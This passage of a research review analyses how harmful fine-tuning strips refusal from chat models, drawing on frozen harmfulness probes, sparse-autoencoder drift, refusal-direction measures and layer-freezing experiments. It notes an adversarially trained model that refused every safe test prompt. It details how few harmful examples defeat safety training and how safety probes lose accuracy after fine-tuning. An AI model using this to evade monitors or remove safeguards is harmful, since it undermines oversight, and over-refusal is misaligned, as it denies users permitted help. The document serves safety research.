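Lee and colleagues tested frozen probes on six chat models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, which is built on Llama; OLMo 2 7B and 13B; Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct; and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed the choice and order of examples and the adapter's starting values. They left out a Mistral model because it refused fewer than 20% of harmful prompts before the attack.

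The probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, fitted separately at 30, 45, 60 and 75% of the layer stack (layers 9, 14, 19 and 24 in a 32-layer model). The data were 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, all from PKU-SafeRLHF, because prompts from different datasets can be too easy to tell apart. For example, a classifier that only counts words separates the harmful prompts of AdvBench from the everyday instructions of Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992.

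At 100 harmful examples, the models had almost entirely stopped refusing. Across the 72 combinations of six models, four depths and three seeds at this dose, the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so it usually still scored harmful prompts higher than benign ones. But its accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was at most 0.60 in 49 combinations. Guessing would score 0.50, since half of the prompts were harmful.

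A uniform shift in scores produces a high AUROC but a useless threshold. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues measured how far the average score had moved, in standard deviations of the original scores. Accuracy was lower when the average had moved farther, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This correlation is partly guaranteed, because accuracy has to fall when a whole set of scores moves past a fixed threshold. It still suggests that shifting reduced accuracy more than scrambling did, since scrambling would have lowered accuracy without moving the average.

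The movement measure ignores direction, but another test shows it. On a set of 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the old threshold's accuracy was as low as 0.33 in some cases. Labeling every prompt benign would give an accuracy of one third, while labeling every prompt harmful would give two thirds. In those cases, fine-tuning had therefore moved nearly all the harmful prompts to the benign side of the threshold.

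### Moving the threshold

If the scores have only shifted, a new threshold should repair the probe. Lee and colleagues kept $w$ fixed and set the new threshold at the 95th percentile of the fine-tuned model's scores on 100 benign prompts, so that the probe would wrongly flag about 5% of them. In four of the models, accuracy on the other prompts then ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. It was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 of OLMo 2 7B but 0.45 to 0.73 at layer 28 of Qwen, where the new threshold made some results worse.

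These figures overstate the probe's performance, because the test reused the prompts on which Lee and colleagues had fitted it. With 400 prompts and several thousand dimensions, a probe can learn quirks of individual prompts, and some of those quirks survive fine-tuning. The frozen probe's AUROC reached 0.997 in some fine-tuned Llama models, whereas probes in the original Llama model scored at most 0.973 on held-out prompts.

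They therefore ran a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, with separate prompts for fitting the probe, setting the threshold and testing. The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. Recalibration raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and on benign prompts, from 0.602 to 0.713. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.091 to 0.130, although the interval at the shallowest layer included zero.

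The recalibrated probe wrongly flagged 4 to 9% of benign prompts, so a balanced accuracy of 0.713 means that it caught only about half of the harmful ones. This is close to the best that the ranking allows at such a low rate of false alarms. If the two groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $d'$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.88, near the middle of the measured range, gives a $d'$ of 1.66. A threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts then catches 51% of harmful ones.

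The same calculation for the original Llama, whose probes had an AUROC of about 0.965 on held-out prompts, gives 82%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different prompts, but it suggests that fine-tuning shifted the scores and probably also reduced the separation along $w$, which changing the threshold cannot restore.

As a control, Lee and colleagues recalibrated the probe for a Llama model they had fine-tuned on benign data. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points, so the old threshold worked better than the new one. This result comes from a single adapter and does not show that thresholds generally stay valid after benign fine-tuning.

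### What word counts and base models can already separate

Lee and colleagues ran two controls that make the surviving AUROC weaker evidence that a model's safety knowledge survives harmful fine-tuning. The first was a classifier that uses only weighted word counts and no language model. For the second, they fitted new probes in three base models, which had never had safety training, and in the chat models built on them.

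| Classifier | Test prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Held out | 0.834–0.846 |
| New probes in three base models | Held out | 0.907–0.944 |
| New probes in the three matching chat models | Held out | 0.946–0.976 |
| Frozen probes in six harmfully fine-tuned models | Same as in fitting | 0.750–0.995 |

The frozen probe beat the word counts in 67 of the 72 combinations, but it had the advantage of familiar prompts. In the stricter Llama test, the weakest frozen probe scored 0.824, barely above the 0.813 for word counts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar problem with probes for malicious inputs in general. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well as the probes, and the probes failed badly on datasets with superficial cues removed.

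The base models are the more damaging control because their probes separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as those in the chat models, with an AUROC only 0.026 to 0.043 lower at the same depth. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving separability is a property of the pre-trained representation. A harmfully fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful topics from benign ones, but its base model could already do so before it was trained to refuse. The AUROC could therefore still be above 0.9 even if fine-tuning had erased everything that safety training added.

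This control also has a gap, because a new probe in a base model might use a different direction from the one that works in the chat model. Tsatsos (2026) largely closes this gap in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to each developer's chat model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the same base model on answers from a stronger model. His prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful questions, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. In the chat models, the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. A direction that separates the prompts in a chat model is therefore already available in the base model.

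#### Rotation without much loss

Tsatsos compared the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts before and after training and found that the direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. This does much less harm than the 80-degree rotation in the earlier example. If the activations form two equal, round clouds, a frozen probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d'$, which is 82% at 35 degrees. At that angle, if a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.90, the old one would still have 0.85.

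In the DeepSeek models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than this rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it does not affect the probe's output. The angle did not predict well how a probe would transfer.

The scores were less stable than the ranking. Tsatsos also ran the probes on a second test set, OR-Bench, using benign prompts that merely sound harmful. The probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the DeepSeek models. The scores seem to have moved towards the harmful side, whereas in Lee and colleagues' tests harmful fine-tuning moved scores towards the benign side. Tsatsos did not measure whether any of the models refused.

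#### Failures that fine-tuning did not cause

A frozen probe can also fail when the weights have not changed. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in each base model. In the same models, that threshold caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports a related problem with prompt adaptation, which steers a model by changing the text before the user's input. A probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the original prompt scored only 0.16 to 0.73 with adapted ones. Padding of the same length also lowered the probe's score, so the drop was not evidence of an effect specific to the adaptation. Lee and colleagues avoid differences in prompt content and length by running the original and fine-tuned models on identical prompts. Their frozen probes show that the activations moved, but not which change in the weights moved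 them.

### Sparse autoencoders as many fixed readers

A probe measures drift along one direction. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, measures it along thousands. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$z = a\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

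The entries of $z$ are called features, and many respond to a recognizable topic or type of text. The function $a$ sets most features to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$.

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works much like a linear probe, with its own weights and threshold. An SAE trained on the original model and applied unchanged to a fine-tuned one therefore acts as a large set of frozen probes. Because these probes were not chosen to detect harm, they can reveal drift that a harmfulness probe misses.

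Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used this method on Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, with SAEs that Google had trained on the same model. He fully fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks and compared activations before and after on up to 100 test examples per task. One task was MultiNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. After 2,000 training examples, the cosine similarity between old and new activations at layer 22 of 26 was still 0.960, but the similarity between their SAE features had fallen to 0.509, according to the paper's introduction, which does not give the dictionary size. In the paper's table for the largest dictionary (262,144 features), the figure is 0.557.

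Chopra fine-tuned another copy on examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. At the same layer, activation similarity was 0.980 and feature similarity was 0.707. This training taught refusal instead of removing it, so we can conclude only that fine-tuning on safety data produces the same contrast.

Two facts help to explain the contrast. A cosine of 0.960 sounds like almost no change, but for a vector of constant length it means a displacement of

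$$\frac{\|\Delta h\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{2(1-0.960)} \approx 0.28,$$

or 28% of the vector's own length. If most of the vector is common to all prompts, such a displacement can be large compared with the differences between prompts. The SAEs also turn small changes into large ones. They output a feature's value if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, a feature that drops from 1.1 to 0.9 disappears completely.

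Chopra interprets the result as hidden rewriting of meaning, but he did not compare it with a random shift in activations of the same size, which would also switch many features on and off. The drop in similarity shows that the input to many fixed feature detectors with thresholds changed noticeably, but not whether fine-tuning changed those features in particular.

Tracking the model's own neurons has a similar problem. Tian and colleagues selected between 1,498 and 4,524 MLP neurons per model that indicated harmful requests in the original model, then measured them again after harmful fine-tuning. Activation had fallen in 44 to 55% of them, about the share that would fall if fine-tuning changed activations in no particular direction, though the paper describes the result as extensive suppression.

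#### The features that respond to harmful requests

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to connect SAE features to refusal. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the matching chat models. Reconstruction error rose by only 7 to 8%, so the SAEs still described the chat models' activations fairly well. However, on tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones.

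The refusal study used layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each version of the model, it listed the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. The study then combined the decoder vectors from each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both combinations in the chat model.

| Features from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | Refusal of harmless prompts after addition |
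|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | below 5% |

Before ablation, all the answers to harmful prompts were safe. Removing the combination from the chat model's features was about as effective as removing the refusal direction itself, though the two vectors were far from parallel. This fits the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that many directions can control refusal.

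The experiment shows that the same fixed readers can respond to harmful prompts through different features after training, and that the new features matter for refusal. But it compares a base model with a chat model, so it is about how refusal arises. The study did not test whether harmful fine-tuning switches these features off again.

Some of the difference between the lists may also come from formatting. Galichin and colleagues gave the chat model its usual template and the base model plain text, then read the activations at the last token before the answer, which differs between the two formats. Their SAEs also keep only the 100 strongest features at each token, so a feature can disappear because others have grown stronger, even if its own input has not changed.

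### Why a probe cannot stand in for the refusal circuit

All these probes are external to the model. Testing a frozen probe on a fine-tuned model measures only how drift affects that probe, and the model's refusal circuitry may respond quite differently to the same drift.

The data used to fit a probe leave its weights undetermined in most directions. The activations of 400 prompts span at most 400 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's residual stream. If a vector $u$ is perpendicular to all of these activations, the weights $w$ and $w + u$ give identical scores on every original prompt, but after a drift of $\Delta h$ their scores differ by $u \cdot \Delta h$. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights sets the component of the weights in these perpendicular directions to zero. Drift in at least 3,696 dimensions therefore doesn't change the probe's scores, even though the refusal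 circuit could use those dimensions.

Lee and colleagues also fitted their probe to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, not to predict refusal. The three base models separate the two kinds of prompt well without safety training. A probe reads one layer at one token, while attention heads can combine information from the whole prompt.

In Lee and colleagues' results, the frozen probe's accuracy at its old threshold was as high as 0.95 in some combinations of model, depth and seed, even after training on 100 harmful examples. In those cases, the probe still worked almost normally at detecting harmfulness, although the model no longer refused. The refusal circuit may have depended on other information that had drifted, or fine-tuning may have changed the circuit itself, since the adapters could alter layers throughout the model. Deciding between these explanations requires experiments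 on the model's own layers, such as restricting which layers can train or giving them the original model's hidden states.

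## How far fine-tuning moves activations relative to the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a more relevant reference for measuring drift than a probe for harmful topics, because such a probe cannot substitute for the refusal circuit. Researchers measure the effect of fine-tuning against this direction in two ways, and papers often call both "drift".

### Projection and re-estimation

Researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves activations along the original model's refusal direction by projecting both models' activations onto it. If $\hat{r}_0$ is this direction scaled to length one, and $h(x)$ and $h'(x)$ are the original and fine-tuned models' activations on input $x$, the drift along that direction is $\hat{r}_0 \cdot h'(x) - \hat{r}_0 \cdot h(x)$.

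Re-estimation computes a new difference in means, $r_t$, from the fine-tuned model's activations and reports its cosine with $r_0$. This measures refusal-direction drift. If both estimates use the same prompts, then

$$r_t - r_0 = \overline{\Delta h}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\Delta h}_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each term on the right is the average activation drift for one group of prompts. Any movement that the two groups share cancels, as it did in the uniform-shift example.

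The refusal direction can also turn while refusal stays the same. Suppose the activations for harmful prompts lie 6 units from those for harmless ones along the reader's weight vector $w$, and fine-tuning moves every harmful activation by 6 units at right angles to $w$. The re-estimated direction turns by 45 degrees, and its cosine with the old one falls to 0.71. But every score $w \cdot h + b$ is unchanged, so the model still refuses.

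The refusal direction at layer $l$ is calculated from activations alone, so it depends only on the weights upstream of that layer. Fine-tuning only those weights can lower the cosine between the original and re-estimated directions, even though layer $l$ and the later layers, which read the direction, are unchanged. If fine-tuning changes only layer $l$ and the layers after it, the cosine stays at exactly 1, even if the model no longer refuses anything.

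Depth complicates the comparison between layers. Researchers usually estimate the direction at the last template token, which is the same token in every prompt, so its embedding cancels when they subtract the means. What remains is a sum over the earlier layers,

$$r^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l-1} d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between what layer $k$ adds on harmful prompts and what it adds on harmless ones, on average. Small changes to many of the $d_k$ can accumulate, so the direction may turn further in deep layers even if fine-tuning changed the weights there no more than elsewhere.

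### How the direction turns during benign fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, re-estimated the refusal direction at every layer as they fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues, using rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices.

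The direction kept turning throughout training in all three models, most in the first epoch and only mildly in the last five. In the two Llama models, the change tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers. Du, Fan and colleagues attribute the early movement to high initial training loss, which can produce large weight updates.

An epoch here covers 16,659 examples, which is too coarse an interval to show whether the direction began to turn at the first update or after a delay. That timing would distinguish a steadily growing offset from Springer and colleagues' curved updates.

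Refusal weakened over the same training. The average attack success rate over six sets of harmful prompts, scored by searching for refusal phrases, rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama 2, from 5.7% to 71.3% in Llama 3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% in Qwen2. Four of the six sets use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal, and these account for much of the weakening. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on plain AdvBench requests and from 1.01 to 4.29 on one set of jailbreak prompts. A direction derived from plain malicious instructions may not describe what changed on jailbreak prompts.

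Du, Fan and colleagues present the link between the turning direction and the lost refusals as a guess at this stage. Their adapters changed the attention matrices, which both read from and write to the residual stream, so fine-tuning changed some of the components that read the activations as well as the activations themselves. They also interpret the absolute value of the cosine, so a value near −1 counts as minor drift. A completely reversed direction would therefore look unchanged, although adding it would push activations the wrong way.

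### Movement relative to a refusal cone

*RefusalGuard* uses both projection and re-estimation, with a cone of refusal directions instead of a single vector. The researchers extracted a cone from the original model at each layer of interest. Its $k$ perpendicular unit vectors form the columns of a matrix $B_0$. A harmful prompt's activation $h$ has coordinates $z = B_0^{\top}h$ along these vectors. The researchers then tracked four quantities during fine-tuning.

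Projected magnitude is the length $\|z\|$. Alignment is the cosine between $h$ and its projection $B_0B_0^{\top}h$, which simplifies to

$$\text{Align} = \frac{\|B_0^{\top}h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

Cone drift compares $B_0$ with a basis $B_t$ that the researchers extracted again from the fine-tuned model:

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\big\|B_0^{\top}B_t\big\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, so this is one minus the average cosine. Finally, interference is the share of a predicted activation change that falls inside the original refusal subspace:

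$$\text{Interf} = \frac{\|B_0B_0^{\top}\Delta h\|}{\|\Delta h\|}, \qquad \Delta h \approx -\eta\,\nabla_h L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\Delta h$ is the change gradient descent would make if it could adjust the activation directly. The weight updates may move the activation differently.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten synthetic harmful examples. The paper gives these values over 1,000 training steps of standard fine-tuning:

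| Step | Alignment | Projected magnitude | Cone drift | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

After fine-tuning, the projection of harmful-prompt activations onto the original refusal subspace was about a third shorter, and the subspace itself had rotated. The cone drift of 0.31 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69, or an angle of about 46 degrees if all the angles are equal.

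The last row matches the values the paper reports for layer 16 under representation fine-tuning (ReFT), so the table probably describes that method. ReFT trains small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers and freezes the model's own weights. If the table does describe ReFT, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41% even though the components that carry out refusal kept their original parameters. That would be fairly direct evidence that changed activations alone can cause the failure. However, an edit close to the output could override a refusal the circuitry had already produced, so the result does not show that all the damage came from upstream.

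The changes from ReFT were largest in the middle of the network. Cone drift was 0.21 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16 and 0.22 at layer 24, and the other three measures also changed most at layer 16. Du, Fan and colleagues found that movement grew with depth in Llama models. They used benign data, LoRA and a single direction, any of which could explain the difference.

#### What the four numbers leave open

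Alignment and projected magnitude are nearly the same measurement here because their ratio is the relative length of the whole activation, which changed by only about 2% over the run. Neither has a sign, so an activation could keep the same alignment while moving to the opposite side of the subspace, where a linear reader would make compliance more likely.

The starting alignment of 0.91 is also surprisingly high, since it means that about 83% of the squared length of a typical harmful activation lies in the refusal subspace, which appears to have four dimensions out of 4,096. A component common to all prompts may account for part of this. The paper doesn't report the four measures for benign prompts, which would show whether the decline is specific to harmful ones.

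Interference needs a baseline for the same reason. A change in a random direction would have an expected interference of about $\sqrt{4/4096} \approx 0.03$, far below the final 0.46. But shrinking the original activation, with no effect specific to refusal, would produce an interference of 0.91.

The paper also reports that harmful activations became more concentrated within the cone. In the original model, they were spread almost evenly over the four coordinates, and the largest accounted for 31% of the total on average. After standard fine-tuning, the largest accounted for 53%, and entropy, the other measure of spread, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. The researchers interpret this concentration as a more brittle form of refusal. However, an average entropy of 1.252 is inconsistent with the 53% figure, because if the largest of four shares averages 0.53, the average entropy can be at most about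 1.21. The other rows of that table have the same problem, so its numbers deserve caution.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Geometric measures describe where activations are but not what the model does with them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more functional test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The test depends on first separating the harmfulness and refusal signals, which a difference in means can mix.

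They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template that follows it. The whole request is available at both positions, but the template also affects refusal. When they removed the template tokens after the instruction, refusal of harmful AdvBench requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85% in Llama-2 7B.

When a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its activations at the end of the instruction still grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped mostly by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

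Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced up to 94% refusals and the refusal direction up to 100%. To tell their effects apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".

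This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, although the researchers applied them differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost no effect otherwise.

Refusal directions also vary less across kinds of harm than harmfulness directions do. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.60 for the harmfulness directions. So fine-tuning that disrupts refusal for one type of request could easily affect refusal for others.

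#### After harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. To score harmfulness, they took the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the mean harmful activation, subtracted its cosine similarity with the mean harmless activation, and averaged the result over all layers. This score barely changed on new harmful requests, even though the models had started to accept them.

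The result suggests that fine-tuning can remove refusal without removing the model's representation of harm. Lee and colleagues' frozen probes showed a much larger shift, but they read the last token of the prompt, where refusal may be the stronger signal. Averaging over layers could also hide a change in a few of them. The paper does not specify whether the mean activations came from the original or the fine-tuned model. If the researchers recalculated the means after training, a shift common to all prompts could leave the score unchanged.

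### Steering a model that no longer refuses

If fine-tuning has only changed the input to the refusal circuitry, supplying the missing input should bring refusals back. To test this, researchers can add the old refusal direction $r_0$ to the fine-tuned activations $f'(x)$ and check whether the output $g'(f'(x) + \alpha r_0)$ is a refusal, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the direction is added.

If the model refuses, the layers downstream of the addition can still turn this signal into a refusal after fine-tuning. The model's failure to refuse ordinary harmful requests must then come at least partly from a signal that is too weak when it reaches those layers. But the layers may also have changed, since a circuit with a higher threshold than before would still refuse if $\alpha$ were large enough.

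A failure to refuse is harder to interpret. In the uniform-shift example, benign prompts score −7 after fine-tuning, and adding the old direction raises the score by 6, to only −1, so the model would still answer even though its reader is unchanged. Testing several strengths and comparing the strength needed to cause refusal before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish a shifted input from a damaged reader.

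Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test. After fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, they recomputed the difference between its mean activation on harmful requests, which it now accepted, and its mean activation on harmless requests it accepted. Adding this difference to the activations in the intermediate layers still made the model refuse new harmless requests at high rates. The effect weakened slightly as the number of harmful training examples grew.

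The paper does not specify which model received the addition. If it was the fine-tuned model, the result would mean that the layers after the addition could still produce refusals. However, the fine-tuned model accepts harmful requests, and at the position where the researchers measured the direction, adding it moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one. The refusals would then have to come from something absent from ordinary harmful requests, such as adding the same vector at other token positions.

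If the researchers instead steered the original model, the result shows that the fine-tuned model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts still differ along a direction that the original refusal circuitry responds to. Either way, the result is consistent with a shift that moves harmful prompts below the refusal threshold but leaves them distinct from harmless ones.

### Directions transferred between models

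*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, by a different team from *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested directions across models explicitly. The base model's refusal direction, which had almost no effect on the Instruct model, also had a very low cosine with the directions of the SFT and Instruct models. Two other transfers that Du and colleagues tried worked better:

| Direction taken from | Model steered | Refusal of harmful prompts, before and after ablation | Refusal of harmless prompts, before and after addition |
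|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.85 |
| SFT | Instruct | 0.98 → 0.36 | 0.0 → 0.98 |

Adding the base model's refusal direction made the SFT model refuse most harmless prompts, even though that direction had a low cosine with the SFT model's own. So a low cosine between two estimated directions does not mean the old one has stopped working. A linear reader's output depends on the added vector's component along $w$, and the new difference in means need not point the same way as $w$.

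Addition also tolerates rotation better than ablation does. Suppose the reader's $w$ points along the new direction and the old direction is at an angle $\theta$ to it. Adding an old vector of the same length gives a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the new one's push, while ablating the old direction leaves a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the separation. At 45 degrees, addition gives 71% of the push, while ablation removes half of the separation. This could explain why addition transferred better than ablation in both rows, and why adding an old direction is a less strict test after fine-tuning.

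Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions, by contrast, remained similar across the base, SFT and Instruct models. On statements about cities, the base model's truthfulness direction changed the Instruct model's answers as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction, with scores of 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 is a complete reversal. The weak transfer of refusal directions is therefore not just a general failure of directions to survive post-training. However, these experiments study the training that creates refusal, not later fine-tuning. The SFT and Instruct models also each descend separately from the base model, so transfer between them does not show that a direction survives a later fine-tune.

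### Adversarial training and a moving refusal mechanism

The tests so far depend on the same layer remaining a good place to measure refusal. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) found that the best layer can change. Lan, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B with ordinary SFT on dialogues and another with R2D2, which trains a model to refuse adversarial prompts while continually updating those prompts to defeat it.

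At each of five checkpoints, the researchers subtracted activations on safe prompts from activations on harmful prompts, at several layers and the last five token positions. From the directions whose ablation barely changed the model's predictions on safe prompts, they chose the one that scored best for controlling refusal. With R2D2, the best direction stayed in a late layer until step 100, then moved to an early one. In the SFT run, this shift happened earlier in training. Measurements at the original layer alone would not have shown it.

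The move to a different layer suggests that the refusal mechanism itself may have changed, but does not prove it. The method picks the highest-scoring layer, so if two layers have similar scores, a small change in either score can change which layer it picks. The early and late layers may also belong to one continuous mechanism. Distinguishing these cases would require tracking the scores of all the layers and the components that write and read the directions.

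The behavioural results show that a lower attack success rate need not mean better judgment. At steps 50 and 100, the R2D2 model resisted every attack in a fixed set but also refused every safe prompt in XSTest. By step 500, it refused only 22.8% of the safe prompts, but the same attacks succeeded 25% of the time. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks against that checkpoint, one method succeeded 61.3% of the time.

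The refusal directions turned further in the SFT run than in the R2D2 run, yet the SFT run's attack success rate ended at 57.8%, slightly below the 64.0% at its reference checkpoint. The refusal direction can therefore drift a lot with almost no loss of safety. The comparison of drift between the two runs is less reliable, because each run has its own reference checkpoint and set of candidate layers. The researchers advise against comparing absolute geometry scores across the runs.

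### What a correlation with attack success cannot show

*RefusalGuard* describes alignment and attack success as tightly coupled in its ten-example experiment, where they have a correlation of −0.98 over the six checkpoints. The number of training steps correlates with attack success slightly more strongly, at 0.99. Anything that changes steadily during training would produce a similar result, whether or not it affects refusal.

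Drift can also result from lost refusal. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves the input to layer 12 unchanged but alters that layer so that it no longer responds to harmful requests. Later layers then receive activations typical of a prompt that the model is about to answer. The re-estimated direction at layer 20 would rotate at the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by the decision to refuse. This rotation would correlate almost perfectly with attack success, even though the original fault was the change in layer 12. The same process would also produce strong movement in deep layers, which Du, Fan and colleagues regard as a likely cause of the safety loss.

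Their later experiments go beyond correlation by penalizing changes in projection onto the refusal direction during training. This reduced both how far the direction rotated and the attack success rate. But a penalty at every layer also restricts how the weights can change, so the improvement could come from preserving the components that read the refusal direction as well as the activations they receive.

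## Fine-tuning some layers while the rest stay fixed

Freezing some layers can separate the effects of upstream drift from those of changes to the refusal circuitry. If training can change only the layers below some boundary, the refusal circuitry above it stays fixed, so any loss of refusal must come from upstream.

### Changing only the lowest layers

Lee and colleagues ran this test on their six chat models. They trained the models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, as in their main experiment, but updated only the lowest one, two or four layers. Before training, the models refused 91 to 100% of the AdvBench prompts. The table shows the share they refused afterwards, with ranges over three training runs.

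| Model (number of layers) | Lowest four layers changed | Lowest two | Lowest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.00–0.03 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Tulu 3 8B (32) | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.11 |
| Yi-1.5-9B (48) | up to 0.32 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.00–0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 0.16–0.30 | 0.14–0.51 | 0.20–0.28 |
| OLMo 2 7B (32) | 0.05–0.14 | 0.01–0.27 | 0.11–0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B (40) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.58–0.96 |

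In Llama, changing layer 0 alone cut refusal to 3% or less. The other 31 layers kept their original weights, including layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in the closely related Llama-3 8B.

The OLMo 2 models are the main exception. When only their lowest layer was fine-tuned, the 7B model still refused up to 70% of the prompts in one run, and the 13B model refused at least 58% in every run. Fine-tuning two layers reduced the 13B model's refusals to 3% or less. Qwen lost most of its refusals but kept more than Llama or Tulu did.

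After the lowest four layers were trained, Llama Guard rated 50 to 95% of the answers unsafe. Training can also stop a model from refusing by wrecking its ability to write, but a model that writes nonsense produces few harmful answers, so that doesn't explain these results.

These runs used LoRA adapters, but Lee and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, with layers 14 to 31, the embeddings and the output matrix frozen. The refusal rate fell to between 0.00 and 0.01, and Llama Guard rated 96 to 98% of the answers unsafe, the same as when every layer could change. However, training only the lower layers fitted the training answers much less well, with a final training loss of 0.39 to 0.42, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the whole network. Removing refusal is apparently much easier than learning to reproduce the harmful answers.

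The average change per trainable weight matrix was 14 to 28% larger in this run than in unrestricted fine-tuning. Changes to the lower layers may therefore do more damage when only those layers are trained than they do in ordinary fine-tuning.

A more serious limitation is that the training data directly rewarded compliance. The gradient for the lower layers passes through the frozen ones, so each update pushes the activations roughly towards values that make the frozen layers produce a compliant response. A search for an adversarial suffix can use the same kind of gradient to change the prompt instead of the lower layers. In both cases, optimization searches for an input on which a fixed network fails, and neural networks usually have many such inputs. So the experiment shows that upstream changes can stop unchanged later layers from producing refusals, but not that fine-tuning on ordinary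 data causes such changes.

### Changing only the later layers

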